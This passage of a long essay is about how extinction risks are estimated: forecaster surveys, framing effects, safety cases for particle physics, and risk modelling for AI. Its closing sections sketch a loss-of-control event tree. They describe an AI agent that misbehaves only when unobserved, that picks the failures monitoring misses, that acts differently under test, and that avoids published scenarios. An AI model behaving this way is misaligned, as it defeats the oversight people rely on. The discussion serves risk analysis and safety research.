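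The AI models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, a narrower spread than among people. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test, which is one reason to take the models' forecasts seriously. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to find out how far this skill carries over to less ordinary questions. The models have also learned from human writing, probably including many published guesses about doom, so I would not count their agreement with human experts as independent evidence.

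### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the tournament's first results in September 2025, after 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But neither group beat a simple rule of predicting no change, which works well for rare events but misses them when they happen.

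Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability they assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

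The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same surprise, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, explains all four results, so multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence for the experts, at about 65 to one. If we treat the results as one piece of evidence worth a factor of three, someone who used to trust the groups equally should now weight them 75:25. This raises the average of their forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

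Even that shift may be too large. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy across all settled questions and their views on long-term risk, and good short-range forecasters include both optimists and pessimists about extinction.

More recent comparisons also favour people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group had put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction,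 at more than 10%.

Even the newer expert panel underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one question. In 2025 its median member gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This is a good reason to discount extinction forecasts that are low because the forecasters expected AI to develop slowly, but it is much less relevant to forecasts that are low because the forecasters expect people to keep control of AI.

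### Percentages, odds and lists

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimates, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed people from the same sample the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to give their estimates as "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

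*A major flaw* (2025), a forum post about the wording of one of the expert panel's questions, cites this 750,000-fold drop to show how much framing matters. For AI, the change in framing cuts expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. None of the disputes about decision theory in the earlier sections depended on a difference this large, and this one came from people in the same sample.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency for a guess to stay close to a number the person has just seen. In one well-known experiment, people guessed that more African countries belonged to the United Nations after a roulette wheel had stopped on a high number. Lightning and presidents may have pulled the answers towards one in a million. But the percentage format has an anchor of its own, since people rarely use percentages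 below 1%. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and the experiment can't tell us which.

It also changed the scale and the examples at the same time. A commenter on the tournament announcement suggested separating their effects by keeping the "1 in X" scale and using familiar examples, such as rolling a five with a die. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would matter, since a hundredfold drop would take the AI experts from 3% to 0.03%.

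Some people also choose a high number because it sounds modest, though knowing little about an event is no reason to think it fairly likely. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

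Listing the ways something could happen tends to raise its judged probability too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler demonstrated this in *Support Theory* (1994). One group estimated, on average, a 58% probability that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other people judged the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same deaths.

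Something similar may have happened in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study in which 272 experts rated 24 separate risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts put at about 20% the chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions. They gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophic results. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be more than 71%:

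1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

Yet the institute's panel put the probability of a disaster with 50 deaths at only 62%, even allowing until 2050 for it to happen. The 24 risks overlap, so a single catastrophe could count under several of them, and the two groups consisted of different experts. Still, adding up separately judged risks and calling the total p(doom) would be unwise.

A list like Carlsmith's, in which every premise must be true, usually has the opposite effect. Survey designers can therefore raise or lower the answer by choosing which kind of list to show.

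### September 2026

Most of the public had not heard of these surveys when p(doom) became news. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published a resignation post that Axios credits with starting the debate. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger then wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

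Others supported the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had estimated the probability at 10–20% on CNN in August, but said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

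Hubinger's figure is far above those in the table for 2026. The panel's experts gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 even if progress was rapid, and 5% by 2050. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Hubinger may know things about Anthropic's models that most of the panel doesn't. But people who think AI is unusually dangerous are more likely to choose careers preventing that danger, so we should expect researchers like Hubinger to give high estimates whether or not those estimates are right.

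The meaning of some estimates also changed as people repeated them. Axios reported Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a chance of human extinction.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and objects that combining many baseless numbers gives only one baseless number. That is too strong as a general rule. In the tournament, the median short-range forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's separate errors partly cancelled out. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and nobody can check extinction forecasts for such an error. Shendruk also worries that talk of extinction distracts us from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake fraud. It may well, but this is an objection to how we divide our attention and doesn't make extinction less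 likely.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) considers what such forecasts are for. He recalls that Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, made experts accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. This method fails if the event kills everyone, because nobody is left to check the forecast. Harford thinks people often make predictions for conversation, attention or reputation, and that even an accurate prediction can overlook what matters. For example, a maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops.

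A p(doom) has the same limitation, because a government can't tell from a figure of 10% whether to guard against engineered viruses or runaway software. Harford sees more promise in forecasts like AIRO's that cover smaller losses, which we can observe and may learn from about larger ones.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The most thorough case against using these estimates, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), predates the September debate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events and don't mind companies using such forecasts, but they object to governments relying on them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that nobody can give one for any particular p(doom). They consider three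 ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

A forecaster could rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough for a reliable estimate. titotal extended the trend in a database of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and got a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. A slight bend in the trend line would make that figure a thousand times smaller.

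A tested theory could let us estimate a risk without past cases. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but we can estimate the risk because physics relates large asteroids to the small ones that do hit. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and we have no comparable theory of either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from an ordinary track record who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of beating G on that score, and about a trillion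 on the Brier score.

These totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, which lets luck hide the difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, and we count only events whose true probability is below 1%, F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The number of questions N needed for the same 95% chance is then given by

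√N = 1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025 ≈ 33

This makes N roughly 1,100, which is feasible for a large tournament. Such a tournament could show who overestimates rare events in general, but not who is right about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes therefore still holds, though their objection about scoring is weaker than it looks.

They doubted that a good record on ordinary questions would identify the people to trust about extinction, and the institute's later results support them, since the tournament found no such link. But they also wrote that if we trust anyone's estimates, we should trust the superforecasters' more than the AI experts'. The later results count against this, because the superforecasters have since done no better than the experts overall and worse on questions about AI.

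Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is powerful and dangerous are more likely to study it. Scoring may also raise estimates, since under the logarithmic score a forecaster receives an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. A forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities therefore does best by reporting their mean, which may be well above the median. They describe this incentive fairly, but an expected-utility calculation needs the mean, for the reasons given in the previous section. They set aside possible underestimates because they hold that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. But companies that build a dangerous technology also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, so it isn't obvious that only those who want restrictions bear that burden.

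One reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by declining to name one. Suppose a regulation would halve the risk of extinction at a cost equivalent to a million lives. It saves more lives than it costs if

0.5 × p × 8 billion > 1 million

which means a risk p above 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the regulation because it isn't worth the cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government may reject it for lack of public justification, whatever the probability. But their own advice also depends on forecasts. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities with the numbers left out.

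A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. I think this is right, and it rules out treating an unknown probability as almost zero.

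Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. A policy-maker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody acts and compare it with the risk after a deflection mission. For AI, there is no case in which nobody acts, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. The commenter concluded that the approach was useless for AI, but we don't need to imagine a world without precautions to use it. We can ask forecasters for the risk with and without a particular measure, and take the difference.

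The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress come close to this, but we can't infer from them what slowing AI down would achieve. Progress might be slow because the science is hard, which could make the world safer in ways that a legal limit on the pace of progress would not. AIRO's researchers have published preliminary forecasts conditional on which policies governments adopt. The first open problem on Alexander's list is whether AI systems are any good at such forecasts.

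## Engineering assessments of rare disasters

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. To assess a nuclear reactor, for example, they work out which parts would have to fail, how often each part fails, and what would happen if several failed together. Physicists have done something similar at least twice for experiments that might conceivably have destroyed the world, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders.

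### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, physicists working on the bomb wondered whether the heat of the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

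Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. According to the abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the losses were always greater, even on extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. But the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell quickly as the starting temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their statement that reaching such temperatures would take far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering.

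We can't turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability without knowing how likely the calculation was to be wrong by 60%. Errors of that size do happen. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, for which the designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two to four times as much, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Konopinski and his colleagues guarded better against such mistakes by deliberately choosing assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

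The only probability anyone seems to have attached to the risk came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe were above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found nothing in the physics that would produce such a number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe called it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

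### Strangelets and black holes

The next scare concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark. Some physicists had proposed that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. If so, a small lump of this matter, called a strangelet, might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

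According to Kent, five things would have to be true for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to be possible, and the collider would have to produce them. A strangelet would also have to survive being slowed down by the surrounding matter, and then fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to reject the first three. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a similar list by Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, which uses labels such as "unlikely" and "exceedingly unlikely" where Carlsmith would put percentages. Glashow and Wilson thought that repeating such words was not enough when the whole planet was at stake.

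Two groups therefore looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions between nuclei for billions of years. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter by now, and stars should be exploding more often than they do. Wit Busza and colleagues and Arnon Dar and colleagues each used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. Kent multiplied such figures by the world's population, then about six billion, as the last column shows.

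| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious (Busza) | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound (Dar) | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious (Busza) | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious (Busza) | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But their bound is two in a billion per year, which over 500 million years allows a greater than 50% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their paper. They removed such remarks after Kent criticised them, but he believes the US government had approved the experiment partly because of the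 original version.

Kent notes that two in 100 million is comparable to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, a risk most people happily ignore. But when one event would kill everybody, the same probability amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thinks nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Anyone averse to risk should find the gamble at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the question, reportedly thought it "absurd" to multiply this probability bound by the world's population.

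De Rujula's objection would be fair if the 120 deaths were a prediction, but Kent presented them as an upper bound, the highest risk that the evidence leaves open. The true risk may be zero, and Kent thinks it is if current theory is right. He claims that the astronomical evidence isn't reassuring enough by itself, so the case for safety has to rest partly on theory. Busza and colleagues held in their revised version that the theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own.

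The bounds from the Moon are also weaker than they look. They correspond to a rate at which cosmic rays would have created an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. At that rate, the chance of creating none is e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's survival would not be very surprising. Its survival rules out a rate with 95% confidence only if that rate would have produced an average of at least three strangelets (e⁻³ is about 5%), which makes every bound from the Moon three times as high.

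By 2008 the concern had moved to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, and to the possibility that it would create tiny black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would matter only if the previous one failed:

- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- Cosmic rays would make the same black holes, and stable ones could have spared the Earth only by losing their electric charge and passing straight through. Current physics suggests that stable ones couldn't lose it.
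- If stable, uncharged black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities of less than one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

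Nobody can be that sure of anything in physics, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is far greater than one in 10⁴⁰. Ord and his colleagues point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

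Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so checking the argument would be more useful than refining the one-in-a-billion estimate. The table shows how the total changes with the risk we assign to the flawed case. Ord and colleagues use the figure in the first row.

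| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths among eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million | 16 |
| The same as in the report | 1 in a billion | 8 |

There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. The argument in the RHIC paper by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. The RHIC safety case also had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed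 out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The risk if a safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" what it should be. We have to estimate it from whatever other evidence we have. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the gap they had found, they still got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. If we have good independent reasons to think an experiment is harmless, one in 10,000 could be far too high, and if the figure were one in 100 million, allowing for a flawed argument would hardly matter.

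The formula is most useful for finding out how much a reassuring figure depends on other evidence. Ord and colleagues apply it to the LHC. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report is only 1 in 10,000. The experiment is then acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given such a flaw, is below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without further argument, though I think the theoretical case against dangerous black holes provides much of that argument.

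A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, both will fail only one time in a million, which is why the three layers of the LHC case are stronger than a single long calculation. But arguments often share assumptions. In the RHIC case, the evidence from the Moon depended on theories about how strangelets form and move, so a mistake in the physics could have undermined both the theoretical and the astronomical arguments. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommends appointing people to look for flaws.

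One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, much as Balfour's Pascal argued about the two shops. That reply works less well for a collider or an AI system, because someone has described how it could cause a disaster.

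For AI, the correction matters mainly to people who think the risk is tiny. Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's premises gave about one in five million. If there were a 1% chance that the reasoning behind them was badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 5%, the total would be about 0.05%, or 2,500 times as high. A high estimate would change by a much smaller factor. With a 10% chance of error and the same 5% risk if the reasoning is wrong, Soares's 77% would fall to about 70%. These corrections apply only if the original figures left out the chance of error.

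### Event trees for reactors and hackers

We have no evidence about the danger of AI comparable to the cosmic-ray evidence used to assess particle colliders, but risk managers often lack evidence of that kind. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without any large statistical trials. In both cases, the probabilities have to come from expert judgment.

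The standard way to organise such judgments is probabilistic risk assessment. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Its event trees start with something going wrong and follow what could happen next. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building leaks in one of every ten such failures. A serious release of radiation should happen once in a million years. If it would kill 500 people, multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.0005 expected deaths a year.

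A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. For example, emergency cooling might fail only when both of its pumps fail. If each pump fails one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both fail one time in 100. But if every pump failure comes from a loss of the power supply they share, both fail one time in ten, and a serious release becomes ten times as frequent. Much of the skill in risk assessment is finding such shared causes.

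Analysts have begun to assess AI risks in a similar way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts with historical data on attacks made without AI. Experts then look at a model's scores on relevant tests and estimate how much the model would help attackers at each step of an attack. The analysts turn these estimates into probability distributions and draw from them thousands of times to get a range for the yearly damage.

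Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on water companies. Ten per cent get into the network, 20% of those reach the control systems, and 5% of those stay hidden long enough to do serious damage. This makes one successful attack a year. If each successful attack costs $40 million, the expected loss is $40 million a year. If a new AI model doubled the chance of success at all three steps, there would be eight successful attacks a year, costing $320 million.

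The steps are connected in the same way as the pumps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at breaking into networks is probably also good at hiding there. Suppose the model is equally likely to double the chance of success at all three steps or at none. From a baseline of one successful attack, the expected number is then the average of one and eight, or 4.5. An analyst who treated the steps as unrelated would multiply by an average of 1.5 at each and get 3.4, a quarter too low. Most current AI risk models treat their quantities as unrelated, partly because the number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five quantities to 45 with ten.

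Bayesian networks can represent these connections. They are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so an analyst can include defences and update the result when new evidence arrives. But for an event that depends on ten others, each of which may or may not happen, somebody has to supply 1,024 separate probabilities. Standard networks also can't represent a cycle in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

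### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Once we have an estimate, we need to decide how much risk is tolerable. Kent cites the rules of Britain's radiation authority for nuclear waste sites. The risk of serious harm to the people most exposed had to stay below one in 100,000 a year, and efforts to reduce it had to continue until it was below one in a million.

Regulators are often stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For decades, Dutch planners used a guideline for hazardous sites, such as chemical plants, that was much stricter for accidents that could kill more people.

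| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency in the Dutch guideline | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 a year |
| 100 | Once in 10 million years | 0.00001 a year |
| 1,000 | Once in a billion years | 0.000001 a year |

The guideline set a limit a hundred times as strict for an accident with ten times as many deaths. This is a form of risk aversion, because planners who cared only about expected deaths would have made the limit ten times as strict.

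Limits like these become unworkable when the whole population could die. Kent takes the British rules to forbid a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. In proportion, the limit for killing everybody would be one in 10¹⁵ a year, and extending the Dutch guideline to eight billion deaths gives about 2 in 10²³. No safety case could show that a risk was so low. Even if the argument had only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it were flawed would have to be below one in a trillion to meet the limit of one in 10¹⁵. Applying such a limit strictly would therefore ban every experiment that could conceivably cause a catastrophe.

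Some people at Brookhaven and CERN suggested comparing the risk from the colliders with the risk from asteroids instead. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out is between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year, so perhaps a smaller artificial risk is acceptable. Kent replies that natural dangers don't excuse avoidable ones. If an industry killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, nobody would accept the defence that far more die of natural causes. He would prefer society to agree on a risk limit before anyone proposes the experiment, with people who have no stake in it helping to decide.

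AI companies mostly set limits based on what their models can do. After 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies published frameworks based on capability thresholds. A typical threshold is the ability to give "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If a model reaches it, the company must take a step such as strengthening its security or pausing the release.

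A company can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but it can't easily find out how many people would misuse them or how well society would defend itself. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. With ten attackers, this adds 0.1 successful attacks on average, and with 10,000, it adds 100. A capability threshold treats both cases alike because the model's capability is the same. Jackson and colleagues add that there is still no agreement on the best way to model AI risk, and that terms like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

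California's current law on advanced AI, SB 53, comes closer to a limit on risk. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, developers must define and assess thresholds for risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The law specifies the size of the disaster but sets no maximum frequency, so it is hard to say what level of risk would fail its test, whereas a factory can fail the British rule about 50 deaths by exceeding the frequency it allows.

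If forecasters are right, AI companies could find it hard to meet even a much looser limit than the British one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, which is about 4% a year, or 200 times the British limit. The comparison is rough, because the British limit applies to a single site and the forecast covers every AI system in the world.

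### Scenarios nobody has listed

An event tree can include only accidents that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. It proposes a system for imagining disasters in the last group before they happen.

Their template is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The government specifies the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, and insurers have to estimate what they would pay out. These details let insurers calculate an estimate even though no such attack has ever happened.

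For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories of catastrophe, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each was likely to happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would multiply the two figures, add the result to its running total, publish it and commission another story. If the underwriters expect a disaster once in 1,000 years and put the damage at $200 billion, it adds $200 million a year to the total. An analyst who had only a 25% chance of thinking of this disaster would, on average, underestimate the yearly loss by $150 million.

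Keeping the teams separate is the best part of the proposal. Describing a disaster in detail tends to make it seem more likely, as Tversky and Koehler's experiments suggest, and writers who spend weeks on a story may come to believe it. Underwriters who did not write the story can more easily judge it nearly impossible. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as uncover neglected dangers. The stories could also show where someone could have prevented the disaster.

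The mathematical case for the proposal is weaker than it looks, because Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the underwriters' estimates of damage average out to zero. They measure how far an analyst who doesn't speculate falls short of the underwriters' total. If the underwriters consistently make disasters seem ten times too likely, their exaggeration will count as an improvement. The terrorism exercise doesn't remove this worry, because the insurers in it mainly estimate how much damage an attack would do. Insurers know a lot about damaged buildings and medical bills, but they have no similar experience of how often an AI system might help to build a weapon.

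Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Disasters may come in clusters or set each other off, and writers may keep inventing variations on familiar stories. A misaligned AI system might read the published scenarios and choose a plan that wasn't among them, so some would have to stay secret. A long list could also make people too confident that it was complete. The proposal seems worth trying to find preventable disasters, even if the running total isn't reliable.

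### What the methods can show about misuse and loss of control

The paper by Jackson and colleagues grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, who discussed misuse of AI and some ways of losing control of it. Misuse is easier to model because people already commit cyberattacks and, much more rarely, try to make biological or chemical weapons. Researchers have records of past incidents and established lists of the steps in a cyberattack. They can also run randomised trials in which some novices get help from an AI model and others don't.

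Suppose in such a trial, novices complete a hacking task 10% of the time without the model, 30% with it, and 15% with a version that has safeguards. The safeguards have removed three-quarters of the added success. This is evidence about risk reduction, which surveys of p(doom) leave out. It covers only one step of an attack, and real criminals may be more skilled or more persistent than the volunteers. But an analyst can put the result into an event tree to estimate how much the safeguards change the expected damage.

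The data are still poor. Incident reports often don't record whether the attacker used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to know what they could have done without it. The ordinary attacks in the records may be a poor guide to one that kills millions, and a model that covers only some of the possible attacks will tend to underestimate the total risk. An estimate that is too low can't show that a system is safe enough to release. It can still help a company choose between two safeguards, because two models may give different estimates of the damage but still show the same safeguard preventing more of it.

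Loss of control has no comparable record. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently take power from humanity, and according to Jackson and colleagues there isn't yet a standard list of the steps it would involve. This lack of similar past cases led Narayanan and Kapoor to reject such probabilities as a basis for policy. Analysts can still draw an event tree, in which an AI agent disobeys its instructions, monitoring misses it, the agent gains money or computing power, and people fail to shut it down. Tests and real incidents provide some evidence about the first two steps. Probabilities for the last two would come almost entirely from expert judgment, as Carlsmith's did.

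Even the evidence about the first step is limited in the same way as the evidence from the Moon. Suppose a company gives its agents a million test tasks and none of them tries to escape human control. With 95% confidence, the rate of attempts is below about three in a million. If customers give the agents a billion tasks, there could still be 3,000 attempts. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that, and it is even weaker evidence if the agents behave better when they recognise a test.

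Event trees also treat failures as chance events, like a pump breaking down, but a capable AI system that wanted to avoid detection might wait until it was unobserved to misbehave. If monitoring catches 99% of ordinary misbehaviour, such a system would look for the kinds that monitoring misses, so its chance of escaping notice could be far higher than 1%. Having people or AI systems try to defeat the monitoring gives a better idea of how it would perform, though they may not think of every method the system could use.

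Some experts at the workshop wanted to fill the gaps with estimates from language models that play the part of human experts. This is cheaper and quicker, and some studies have found that the models' estimates agree closely with people's. But estimates from AI systems can't be the main evidence that similar systems won't deceive us. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models of the same risk and having each developer's risk model audited by someone who didn't help build it. Agreement between the risk models would be encouraging, but as with the arguments about RHIC, it would mean little if they all relied on the same doubtful assumption.

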